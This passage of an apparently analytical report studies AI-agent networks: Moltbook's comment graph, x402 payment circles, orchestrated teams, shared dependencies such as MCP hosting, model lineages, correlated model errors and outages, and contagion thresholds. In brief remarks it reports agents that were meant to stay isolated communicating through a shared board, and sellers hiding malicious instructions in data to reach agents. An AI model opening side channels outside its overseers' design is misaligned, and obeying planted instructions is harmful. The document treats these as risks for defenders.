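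Moltbook has the same combination of a high average and a low triangle count. Zhu and colleagues take the high average as a sign of a cohesive community with tight local groups. Given how star-like the outgoing links are, many of the triangles may instead consist of an ordinary agent and two accounts that comment on nearly everything. (The averages also differ among themselves, perhaps because some software counts an agent with a single contact as 0 and some leaves it out.)

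*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* reports both more clustering and fewer closed triangles than in a null model with the same degrees, which is contradictory. This may be partly because the paper counts triangles in a random sample of 5,000 agents but measures clustering across the whole network. The paper also defines clustering with the triangle formula, but the value it reports is higher than in nearly all human networks, which would be less surprising if it were an average over agents.

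### People, floods and missing comments

It isn't clear how many of Moltbook's accounts are independent AI agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. Wiz also found that the forum had no way to check whether an agent or a person was writing.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous posting from human-prompted posting. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and human prompts will make those intervals less regular. For each of 7,807 accounts with at least three posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their mean. The ratio was below 0.5 for 26.5% of accounts, which Li takes as a sign of autonomy, and above 1 for 36.8%, which Li takes as a sign of human prompting. The rest were in between. Li also traced six themes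 that had made Moltbook famous, including its lobster religion and its manifestos against humanity, and none had started with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals.

A natural experiment supports the method. After a security breach, the forum was offline for about 44 hours, and all owners had to log their agents in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, as expected if people were watching those accounts. Still, irregular timing is only indirect evidence of human involvement, because an agent that responds to events such as price changes or emails would also have irregular timing. The other signs of human involvement that Li checked, such as owners with throwaway Twitter accounts, had only a weak positive correlation with irregular timing.

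The evidence for mass automation is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments in Li's data, and nearly all of those with a readable date came on 5 February. When several of the four accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. Two of them, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, are among Price and colleagues' top twenty commenting hubs, so a single script produced at least some of the measured hubs. These four accounts' comments on 5 February can't explain all the hubs, because Li, Ma and colleagues' data end on 4 February and already contain the account with 16,879 links.

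Many comments are also unrelated to the post they answer. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* reports that in Moltbook's first three and a half days, 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16.1% of all messages. A program that pastes a cryptocurrency advertisement under every new post gains a link in the network each time, even if it has not read any of the posts.

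Price and colleagues' network is also missing links because they could retrieve at most 100 comments per post. The missing links are at the posts that attracted the most attention, so the network undercounts incoming links to popular authors. The loss could be large. De Marzo and colleagues report that, over eight months, only 0.49% of posts had 100 or more comments, and these posts held about 62% of all comments. The share of links lost may be smaller, though, because about half of all the comments they stored were on posts flooded by spam, and a hundred comments by one account on one post make only one link.

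### Whether the hubs last

A network's hubs can change over time. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate comment network for each day and ranked the agents by PageRank, a score that is high for agents that receive comments from other high-scoring agents. They classed every agent above the largest gap in score between neighbours in the ranking as a *supernode*. No day had more than nine supernodes, and they changed from day to day. The share of PageRank held by the top accounts also fell sharply after the first few days. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the forum had no lasting leaders.

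The falling share is weak evidence for this. PageRank scores add up to 1, so each account's share tends to shrink when thousands of agents join, even if the leaders keep their places. The turnover of names is stronger evidence, although part of it may be noise. Price and colleagues published a ranking by PageRank, as did Li, Ma and colleagues for an overlapping period, and only three accounts appear in both top tens. Both lists rank the agent eudaemon_0 first, so at least one hub stood out for longer than a day. Anyone who wants to protect or monitor hubs may find that last week's list is already out of date.

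Li, Li and Zhou also tested whether commenting on a post affects what an agent writes later. They compared an agent's posts before and after the comment, using windows of about 20 posts, and found that the later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones. This raises doubts about whether a comment should count as a link, since a link should allow one agent to affect another. But the test covers only agents that post a great deal. In Price and colleagues' data, only 1.5% of the agents that posted wrote more than ten posts. The test also measures general drift in subject matter, so it could miss an agent that follows a single malicious instruction without changing what it usually writes about.

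### Moltbook after February

Nearly all these network measurements describe Moltbook's first two weeks, which were not typical. De Marzo and colleagues followed the forum from 27 January to 6 October 2026 and collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments. Weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell more than tenfold. By October, only a few tens of new agents a day started posting or commenting, though the forum still had roughly 10,000 new posts a day. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has since bought Moltbook.

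Posts remained very unequally divided among communities, and discussions remained wide and shallow. Even those with 25 or more comments typically had a chain of only three replies. The number of comments per post followed a power law during the launch, but a log-normal distribution fitted better over the whole period. De Marzo and colleagues nevertheless warn that the "scale-free structure of engagement networks" lets misinformation spread without any threshold. But the distributions they fitted describe posts and communities, not how many contacts each agent has.

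Ting and colleagues measured a later but very small comment network. They planned to collect 10,000 posts and got 3,050, with 5,839 comments. The network's average degree and density imply only about 380 agents. Compared with the February networks, its average clustering was much lower, at 0.109, and its modularity slightly higher, at 0.352. It had 366 *strongly connected components*, groups in which every agent can reach every other by following the direction of the links. Almost every agent was therefore in a component of its own, so there was hardly any exchange in both directions. In February, 38% of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' network belonged to a single component. Moltbook may have become less conversational, but a small sample also breaks up such components, so this comparison cannot show whether it did.

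### Payments between agents

x402 is a system that lets agents pay for data, computing power and other services. An agent asks a website for something, receives a price and signs a payment in a digital dollar. A third party, the *facilitator*, then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the transaction fee. Because the blockchain is public, anyone can see every payment, though not who or what controls the accounts.

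Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 280 days of payments on Base, the main blockchain in their study, up to 23 June 2026. In that period, 491,587 accounts sent 136.7 million payments to 116,781 accounts. The payments totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each on average. The Gini coefficients for payments sent, payments received and money spent were all above 0.98, and three recipients received more than half of the payments.

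Ling and colleagues drew a link from each payer to each recipient. They left out the facilitators' accounts, which handle every payment and would have appeared as the centre of the economy. A payer had about 1.5 recipients on average. The network consisted of separate stars, each with one recipient at the centre and its payers around it. The 20 largest stars accounted for 93% of all payments. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. Almost no links ran in both directions, and there were few chains in which one agent bought from a second that bought from a third.

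This is not how people usually imagine an economy of agents, but there is nothing suspicious about a star as such. A shop and its customers form one too. To find out whether the payers were real customers, Ling and colleagues traced where their money came from and where it went afterwards. They divided the payments into three groups:

- In 21.2% of payments, no money went to anyone else. Nearly all of these were accounts paying themselves, and the rest belonged to closed loops. Three accounts made 27 million payments to themselves and then stopped within two seconds of each other.
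- In another 63.8%, payer and recipient belonged to the same cluster of accounts, usually because one source had funded the payers.
- In the remaining 15.0%, the money reached someone outside any cluster that Ling and colleagues could identify.

The first two groups add up to 84.98% of all payments. In one cluster, a funder supplied 337 accounts with identical sums of 40 or 50 dollars. The accounts made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which sent 98% of its income back to the funder. This costs the operator almost nothing because the facilitators pay the fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. The operator gets a large number of transactions, which investors and the press may take as a sign of success.

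Operators therefore manufacture much of the network's shape, including the size of its hubs and the apparent number of participants. The 112 most active paying accounts made half of all payments, but grouping accounts by operator reduces that number to three. A fleet of 337 accounts running one script is closer to one node than to 337, and the 88 agents that the average Moltbook owner had registered may also represent far fewer than 88 separate participants.

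Ling and colleagues do not call the second group fake, because a company that manages accounts for its customers' agents may fund all of them from one treasury, and on the blockchain that looks much like an operator paying itself. The proportions also change if one counts money instead of payments, with 29% of the money going to recipients outside any known cluster. But only $187,861 of it demonstrably reached a service listed in x402's public catalogue, so the genuine part of this economy could be anywhere from that amount to about $20 million.

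The catalogue is no better as a map of the network. The 25,163 services it listed on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned $10 or more. A network drawn from the catalogue would include 187 recipients that had never been paid and miss most of the accounts that receive money.

Even a perfect record of payments would show only part of what passes between agents, because it would leave out the data being bought, which moves in the opposite direction, from seller to buyer. If a seller at the centre of a star-shaped network hid malicious instructions in its data, they would reach all the agents around it.

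### Orchestrated teams

Many agents work in teams run by an orchestrator. Li mentions Microsoft's AutoGen, a framework for building teams of agents, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents coordinate directly without a person in between. Unlike Moltbook or x402, these teams leave no public record of who sent what to whom, so there are no comparable measurements of their degrees or clustering.

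A team with an orchestrator and nine workers is designed as a star with nine links. All communication between workers goes through the orchestrator, which can check it or hold it back. In practice, workers often need access to the same material. If four of them edit the same set of files, each can leave text there that the other three will read. This adds six links between workers, none of which the orchestrator controls. If all nine edit the same files, they add 36 links and the star becomes a complete graph. A protocol for direct messages between workers has the same effect. Shared tool servers and models can also make workers fail together, even where they provide no link between them.

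The developer's diagram shows the intended links between agents, which may not be the ones the agents use. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated came to communicate through one shared message board. To find the actual network, the developer would have to record every input that each agent receives, including files and search results, and trace each one to the agent that wrote it. A log of the orchestrator's messages would show only the star of links between the orchestrator and the other agents.

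## What do deployed agents depend on in common, and what fails with it?

Records of comments, payments and messages show which agents can affect each other. They leave out the services an agent needs to run, such as a language model, the servers that provide its tools, the computers that host them, and an identity service that checks its logins. Agents that have never exchanged a message can stop together, or make the same mistake, when a service they share has a fault.

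### A graph with two layers

A graph can show this kind of common-cause failure by placing agents in one layer and the things they depend on in another, with links only between the two layers. An agent usually needs several dependencies at once, which makes it less reliable than any one of them. If its model, tool server, host and login service are each available 99% of the time and fail independently, all four are available together only about 96% of the time.

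Suppose 1,000 agents have no links to each other and each depends only on a model provider. Each provider is down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Average number of agents down | Time with at least 500 down | Time with all 1,000 down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate provider for each agent | 10 | Practically never | Practically never |
| One provider for all | 10 | 1% | 1% |
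| Two providers, 500 agents each | 10 | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two providers, and agents can switch | 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Splitting the agents over two providers makes a total outage a hundred times rarer, but makes an outage that stops at least half of them almost twice as common. Letting agents switch providers helps much more, as long as either provider can serve all 1,000 agents and the two are independent. If both rent computers in the same data centre, and it is down 0.1% of the time, all the agents are down at least that often, which is ten times as often as in the last row. The graph then needs a third layer for what the providers themselves depend on.

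Economists measure the concentration of a market with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares, $H=\sum_i s_i^2$. It is 1 if one provider serves everyone and 0.5 if two providers have equal shares. For agents that cannot switch, the index also describes how strongly they fail together. If $F$ is the fraction of agents that are down, and each provider is independently down with probability $p$, then

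$$\mathrm{Var}(F)=p(1-p)H.$$

Concentration leaves the average of $F$ unchanged, but the variance grows in proportion to $H$.

### Who hosts the tool servers

Many agents get tools over the internet from remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). For *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 of these servers in June 2025, and 76 responded. Of those, 65 had internet addresses belonging to Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Three other networks had three servers each, and two had one each. This gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 0.736, far above Sohail's threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market.

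The result depends heavily on how Sohail chose the sample, which included all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts the servers it lists. Of the 76 servers that responded, 20 came from the official registry and 56 from Smithery. All of the Smithery servers, and none of the others, were on Smithery's own domain. Most of the sample therefore reflects one company's choice of network.

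Recomputing the index for the official registry takes one assumption, that Smithery's servers are all on the same network. That network must be Cloudflare, because no other had more than three servers. This leaves nine official servers on Cloudflare, and the 20 divide into 9, 3, 3, 3, 1 and 1:

$$H=\frac{9^2+3\cdot 3^2+2\cdot 1^2}{20^2}=0.275.$$

An index of 0.275 corresponds to 3.6 networks of equal size, and 0.736 to 1.4. Smithery alone would score 1, so a combined sample can score anywhere between 0.275 and 1, depending on how many servers come from each registry. Sohail acknowledges that the 150-to-29 ratio inflates Smithery's share of the sample but does not correct the index for it.

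Cloudflare remains the largest network in the official registry, with nine servers (45%). The index is only just above the threshold for high concentration, and would have been below it, at 0.24, if one of Cloudflare's servers had been on one of the two smallest networks instead.

The two registries together cover only a small part of the ecosystem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used search engines that scan the internet and found 7,973 live servers, about a hundred times as many as in Sohail's sample. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which confirmed 640 servers from eleven kinds of source, warns that curated samples give biased estimates of what is exposed on the internet.

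An internet address also shows only which company receives a request first. Cloudflare often passes requests on to computers elsewhere, so the servers behind it could have many different hosts or share a few. The index gives every server the same weight, even if one has a thousand times as many users as another.

Tools can also depend on the same login service. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Of these, 81 relied on authorization from an outside platform or service. If that outside login fails, every tool that relies on it stops working, even if the tool's own server is still running.

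### Whether agents could use other tools

A failed tool does less harm if an agent can replace it. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1.3 million tools from the source code of MCP servers listed on 17 marketplaces. They sorted 953,172 of the tools into 58,915 capabilities, such as sending an email through Gmail. By this classification, roughly three quarters of the tools have 20 or more alternatives, and only about 1.5% have none. But the tools without alternatives are the only ones for 24.8% of the capabilities.

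These figures are compatible because each capability with a single tool adds only one tool to the total. There are about 14,600 such capabilities, and their tools make up 1.5% of all tools. How much these capabilities matter depends on how often agents need them, which a count of tools does not measure.

The study also does not establish whether the most heavily used tools have substitutes, because its only measure of popularity is GitHub stars. Projects with at least one irreplaceable tool had a median of two stars, and the others had a median of one. Use is probably more concentrated than supply. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) reports that software and other IT tools make up 67% of published MCP tools but account for 90% of server downloads.

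Tang and colleagues also did not test whether an agent could switch tools. In a sample they checked, only 85% of pairs of tools with the same assigned capability were comparable. Even comparable tools can require different inputs, and an agent needs permission to use the replacement. Some alternatives may also be out of date, since 60% of the groups of comparable tools that came from more than one project included both recently active projects and ones that were not recently active.

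Alternatives can also share a hidden dependency. The 18 tools that send email through Gmail come from different projects, so an agent can switch to another if one has a bug or its developer abandons it. But if Gmail fails, none of the 18 can send email.

### Models with common ancestors

A flaw in a language model can affect every agent that runs on it, and may also pass to models built from it. Developers often start from an existing model, then train it further, attach a small trained module, compress it, or merge it with another. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) traced these relationships on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, up to February 2026. Their network has 685,139 models and 682,785 links, each running from a model to a parent it was built on. Of these models, 61,386 (9%) are *base models*, which have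 no parent in the network. The number of direct derivatives per model is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few models have far more than most.

The largest connected part of the network contains 299,490 models, or 43.7%, but these models need not all share an ancestor. A merged model belongs to the families of all its parents, so a single merge can connect two otherwise unrelated families. The network has 29,362 separate parts, fewer than half the number of base models, so many families must be connected this way. A flaw in one base model could therefore reach far fewer than 43.7% of the models.

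Not every descendant of a model will inherit its flaws. A compressed copy probably behaves much like the original, but further training may remove a flaw or introduce a new one. Estimating how many agents could fail together also requires knowing how many run on each model. The lineage network gives an abandoned experiment the same weight as a widely used model, and it omits closed models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

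### Different models, the same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps an operator avoid a shared flaw only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

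Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. Pairs of more accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where they had the data, shared architectures. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though they had no publicly known connection.

Errors in the answer key might explain part of this pattern. If the key is wrong, accurate models will all give the right answer and be scored as making the same mistake. Some questions also have one wrong option that is much more plausible than the rest, so even unrelated models would often choose it.

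Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm uses a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviews the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. Some agreement is justified, because a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere. But if one model underrates a qualified applicant, other firms' models are more likely to do the same, even though the firms never communicate.

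*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions. With that correlation, averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters would reduce the variance of the error by only 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, within the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper gives for people, the reduction would be 53%. Some of the correlation probably arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The comparison with people is only rough, because the human figures date from 2014 and presumably come from other questions.

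Voting among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If the 15 models had made errors independently, a majority vote would have been right 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

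### Outages in 2025 and 2026

Outages are easier to observe than shared mistakes. On 10 September 2025, Claude's website, its coding agent Claude Code, and the API that other companies' software uses to reach Claude all went down for around half an hour (Edwards, 2025, *Developers joke about “coding like cavemen” as AI service suffers major outage*). Any agent that relied on that API and had no backup would have stopped too.

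On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the companies' explanations. OpenAI said a routing error that began at about 7:43 a.m. Pacific time had locked some users out of ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for errors in several Claude models and Claude Code, and said the effects had ended by 9:16 a.m. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok was down for three hours and 37 minutes.

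The disruption also reached agents from other companies. 9to5Google reported that Cursor, a coding agent, confirmed an outage caused by those at Claude and Grok. This is a common-cause failure because Cursor's users lost service together without a fault spreading from one user's agent to another's. The reports do not give the number of agents that stopped.

The Claude and Grok failures may have had a common cause. A few months earlier, Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was renting this SpaceX data centre for $1.25 billion a month. Two rival models that look independent to an agent's operator can therefore depend on the same company for computing power. But SpaceXAI's apology did not name the affected partners, and Xinhua notes that public information had not confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's routing error seems to be a separate problem.

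### When a backup spreads the failure

Outages can also overlap because traffic moves from a failed service to its competitors and overloads them. Motter and Lai (2002) described this kind of *overload cascade* in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*. In their model, something such as electricity or data travels between every pair of nodes by the shortest route. The load $L_j$ of node $j$ is the number of these routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

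$$C_j=(1+\alpha)L_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the spare capacity as a fraction of the initial load. When a node fails, the routes that used it have to go another way. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity fails as well, which diverts more traffic, and so on until no node is overloaded. In networks where a few nodes carry most of the load, removing one of them can break up the network, while removing a random node usually does little.

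The same mechanism can undo the benefit of a backup provider. Suppose the two providers in the earlier example have 500 agents each and 30% spare capacity, enough for 650. If one fails and its agents switch to the other, the second provider is overloaded by 1,000 agents and fails too. All the agents are then down whenever either provider fails, or 1.99% of the time. If the agents couldn't switch, all 1,000 would be down only when both providers failed at once, or 0.01% of the time. Agents that automatically retry failed requests would add still more traffic.

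With $n$ providers of equal size, the failure of one increases the load on each of the others by a fraction $1/(n-1)$, so each needs at least that much spare capacity. This is 100% with two providers, 25% with five and 10% with eleven. Unequal sizes make the failure of the largest provider much more dangerous. If three providers have 700, 200 and 100 agents and each has 30% spare capacity, the two larger ones can take over all the agents of the smallest. But if the largest fails, the other two can serve only 390 of the 1,000 agents.

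These examples assume that an overloaded provider stops completely. A real provider can refuse the excess requests and keep serving the 650 agents it has room for. Its competitor's failure then stops 350 agents instead of 1,000.

While a shared provider has plenty of spare capacity, agents depend on it without affecting each other through it. Near its limit, one agent's requests can delay or block another's, so an overload is not purely a common-cause failure.

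Overload cascades among agents remain a prediction from models. In March 2026, Stein described the structural risks of AI agents, including cascades of agent actions that destabilise critical sectors, as mostly theoretical. Displaced traffic could explain two details of the September 2026 outages. Gemini's users reported failures and slow responses while the other services were down, and OpenAI had a second period of errors after its first fix. But Google did not confirm an outage, and eWeek notes that no company had linked the incidents. Cursor's outage resulted from the failure of services it depended on, not from an overload cascade.

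### One repair for everyone

A shared provider can also repair a fault for all its users at once. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI applied a fix about 34 minutes after the routing error began, and users did not have to change anything on their own computers. The second period of errors shows that one repair may not be enough, but only OpenAI had to make the repairs.

Servers run by different operators can share the same flaws, and each operator has to fix its own. Zhou and colleagues found at least one login flaw in each of the 119 servers they tested, and 96.6% of the servers had flaws in how they register new client programs. If all those servers had used one login system, a flaw in it would have exposed all of them until it was fixed, but one correction might have been enough.

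Smithery provides some evidence that centralisation improves security. It runs a common login system for the servers it hosts. Of the 56 in Sohail's sample, 53 required a login and the other three failed to connect properly. Among the 20 servers outside Smithery, only ten required a login and seven let anyone list their tools. Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may simply be more careful about security. The common login also prevents outsiders from checking the tools behind it.

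Whether a repair reaches every agent depends on who controls the shared part. When a company corrects a model it hosts, every agent using the model through its service receives the new version, along with any new fault. Developers who download an open model and build their own versions can inherit its flaws, but a correction to the original does not change those versions, so each developer has to rebuild or patch them separately.

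## When does a network's shape decide whether something spreads?

A shared fault can stop agents that have no links to each other. But when something passes from agent to agent, the network may matter a great deal, depending on what an agent needs before it adopts the thing being passed. In a *simple contagion*, contact with one adopter can be enough, as with a cold or a football score. In a *complex contagion*, an agent needs reinforcement from several contacts, as many people do before they join a strike, so a network that spreads a simple contagion can still stop a complex one.

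### The epidemic threshold

The standard model of simple contagion is a disease that leaves no immunity. An infected agent recovers at rate 1, and until then it infects each healthy contact at rate $\lambda$. It stays infected for an average time of 1, so if every agent has $k$ links, each infected agent infects about $\lambda k$ others while infections are still rare. The infection spreads if $\lambda k$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below, so the *epidemic threshold* is $\lambda_c=1/k$. In *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated this on networks whose agents had nearly equal numbers of links, 6 on average, and found a threshold of 0.164, close to the predicted 1/6.

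For networks with unequal degrees, they wrote a separate equation for each degree. Let $\rho_k$ be the infected share of agents with $k$ links, and let $\Theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected agent. When the infection is steady, recoveries balance new infections:

$$\rho_k=\lambda k\,\Theta\,(1-\rho_k).$$

An agent with $k$ links is at the end of $k$ links, so a random link leads to such an agent with probability $kP(k)/\langle k\rangle$, where $P(k)$ is the share of agents with $k$ links and $\langle k\rangle$ is the average degree. This assumes an *uncorrelated* network, in which an agent's degree says nothing about the degrees of its contacts. It follows that

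$$\Theta=\sum_k \frac{kP(k)}{\langle k\rangle}\,\rho_k .$$

While infections are rare, $1-\rho_k$ is close to 1 and $\rho_k$ is about $\lambda k\Theta$. Putting this into the sum gives $\Theta=\lambda\Theta\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, so the infection can keep itself going only if $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\langle k\rangle}{\langle k^2\rangle}.$$

The degree is squared because an agent with more links is both more likely to catch the infection and likely to pass it to more agents.

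In a network of 990 agents with 4 links each and 10 hubs with 200 each, the average degree is 5.96 and the average squared degree is 415.84, of which the hubs contribute 400. The threshold is $5.96/415.84$, or about 0.014. In a regular network of degree 6, which has almost the same number of links, it is about 0.17. An infection that passes along a link once in 50 opportunities would die out in the regular network and persist in the one with hubs.

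This example exaggerates the difference, because the formula would require each pair of hubs to share 6.7 links on average. If two agents can have at most one link between them, each hub has no more than 9 links to other hubs and at least 191 to ordinary agents. Recalculating with these numbers gives a threshold of about 0.04, still only a quarter of the regular network's.

The formula also accounts for the vanishing threshold of very large scale-free networks with an exponent of 3 or less. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani used the vanishing threshold to explain how computer viruses could persist for so long while each infected only a tiny fraction of computers. Records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 showed typical lifetimes of 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. An ordinary threshold could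 explain this only if every virus happened to spread at a rate barely above it.

Without a threshold, hubs can keep a weak virus alive at a very low level. For a network grown by Barabási and Albert's rule with three links per new node, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive an infected share of about $2e^{-1/(3\lambda)}$ when $\lambda$ is small. At $\lambda=0.05$ this is 0.25% of the nodes, while the infection would die out in a regular network with the same average degree.

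### Fixed contacts, immunity and direction

The formula for $\lambda_c$ is exact only if agents keep their number of links but constantly change whom they are linked to, as Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010) explain in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*. On a fixed network, a hub and its contacts can sustain an infection by themselves, because the hub infects some of its $k$ contacts and they infect it again after it has recovered. This happens if $\lambda^2k$ is above 1, so a hub with 200 contacts can sustain an infection at any $\lambda$ above 0.07. The largest hub then acts as a permanent source of infection for the rest of the network, whether or not the degrees follow a power law.

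If agents become immune when they recover, a hub can catch the infection only once and this mechanism fails. The threshold is then $\langle k\rangle/(\langle k^2\rangle-\langle k\rangle)$, which Castellano and Pastor-Satorras found works well in simulations on fixed networks. An AI agent is immune to a false claim if it stores the correction permanently, but it can pick up the claim again if it loses the correction when its memory is cleared.

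The formula's $k^2$ term also assumes that every link works in both directions. If links are directed, $k^2$ becomes the number of links through which an agent can catch something times the number through which it can pass it on. A hub then substantially lowers the threshold only if it has many of both. On Moltbook, the accounts that received the most comments were different from those that wrote the most. If popular authors read little and prolific commenters have few readers, the forum's hubs contribute less to the spread of a simple contagion than their total number of links suggests.

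### When each agent can send only so much

So far we have assumed that an agent infects each of its contacts at the same rate however many it has, so a hub with 200 links sends 50 times as much in total as an agent with 4. This is reasonable for a forum post, which takes the same effort to write whether 4 agents read it or 200, but less reasonable for one-to-one conversations if each agent has time for only a limited number of them.

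In the *contact process*, an infected agent makes $\lambda$ attempts in total before it recovers, each directed at one randomly chosen contact. *An overview of epidemic models with phase transitions to absorbing states* (2020) gives its mean-field threshold as $\lambda_c=1$, regardless of the degree distribution. This is because two effects of degree cancel out. An agent with 200 links is 50 times as likely as an agent with 4 to be at the other end of a given link, but it uses that link a fiftieth as often. Hubs still catch the infection more easily, since each hub in the example receives about 34 times as many attempts as the average agent, but they don't infect more agents than others do.

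Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, prove a similar result for false claims among AI agents. In their model, an agent that receives the claim either rejects it or adopts it and repeats it until the agent is corrected. Suppose each exposure leads to adoption with probability $q$, and each adopter causes $b$ exposures before it is corrected, divided evenly among its recipients. The growth factor per generation is then $qb$ on every network in which each agent has at least one recipient, because adding recipients only reduces the number of exposures each one gets.

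Two series of simulations, totaling 21,000 runs, used regular networks of 32 agents. In one series, every link carried the same exposure however many links an agent had. With $q=1/3$, going from 16 to 30 links per agent raised the growth factor from 0.64 to 1.20 and the chance that at least seven agents adopted the claim from 4.6% to 19.6%. In the other series, each agent had a fixed exposure budget, and the growth factor stayed constant as the number of links changed. At a growth factor of 1.2, the chance of reaching at least seven agents still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links per agent. A network's shape can thus affect the size of an outbreak without affecting the threshold.

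*Rare region effects in the contact process on networks* (2011) places the true threshold slightly above the mean-field value of 1 on networks with few links per agent. An infected agent wastes some of its attempts on the contact that infected it, and it wastes more of them when it has fewer contacts. This correction is small compared with the twelvefold difference between the two thresholds in the earlier example, so hubs still matter much more for broadcasting than for one-to-one exchange at a fixed rate.

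### Reinforcement and wide bridges

Centola and Macy (2007) argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* that links between distant parts of a network speed up the spread only of simple contagions, which a person can catch from a single contact. Sociologists had long expected such links to speed up the spread of almost anything. Granovetter argued in 1973 that news of a job travels furthest through acquaintances, because close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news.

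A complex contagion requires exposure to more than one source, not just repeated exposure to the same one. If one contact's message has a 10% chance of working each time, an agent that receives it ten times adopts with a probability of $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. This is still a simple contagion, because one contact was enough. Centola and Macy give several reasons why people may want more than one source. A story is more credible when it comes from independent witnesses, a protest is less risky with more participants, and a new technology such as the fax machine is more useful when others have it.

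Suppose 100 agents form a ring, each linked to the two nearest agents on either side (4 links each). An agent adopts a behaviour once two of its contacts have it, and two adjacent agents have it at the start. The next agent on each side is linked to both starting agents, so it adopts in the first step. The agent after that is linked to this new adopter and to the nearer starting agent, so it adopts in the second step. The behaviour advances by one agent per step on each side and reaches the remaining 98 agents in 49 steps.

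If the same 100 agents instead have 4 random links each, and two linked agents are the seeds, each seed has three other links. One seed's three other contacts have nine free link ends between them, out of about 390 in the network. The chance that one of the other seed's three links attaches to any of these is about $3\times 9/390$, or 7%. In the other 93% of cases, no agent has two adopting contacts, so nothing spreads. Even if one agent does adopt, the chance that another follows is only about 9%.

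By contrast, a simple contagion that always passes along a link spreads faster on the random network. It needs about five steps there and 25 on the ring.

Centola and Macy explain the difference by the *width of bridges*, the number of links that join one neighbourhood to the next. If an agent needs two contacts to convert, spreading to a new neighbourhood takes three links. Two convert the first agent there, and the third gives the next agent one contact, with the newly converted agent as its second. The bridges on the ring are three links wide. A link to a random distant agent is a bridge of width one, and removing a local link to create it can stop the spread along the ring. If every agent has 10 links instead of 4, the bridges are 15 links wide, and the network can lose some of those links without stopping the spread.

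They tested this on a grid of 40,000 nodes with 8 links each, redirecting a growing share of the links at random while keeping the number of links per node the same. When adoption required two contacts, a few random links made no difference, and somewhat more sped up the spread. The behaviour stopped spreading once about 10% of the links were random, or about 3% when adoption required three contacts. In every run it reached either at least 99% of the nodes or fewer than 1%, so a small change in the network could make a behaviour that was almost certain to spread almost certain to fail.

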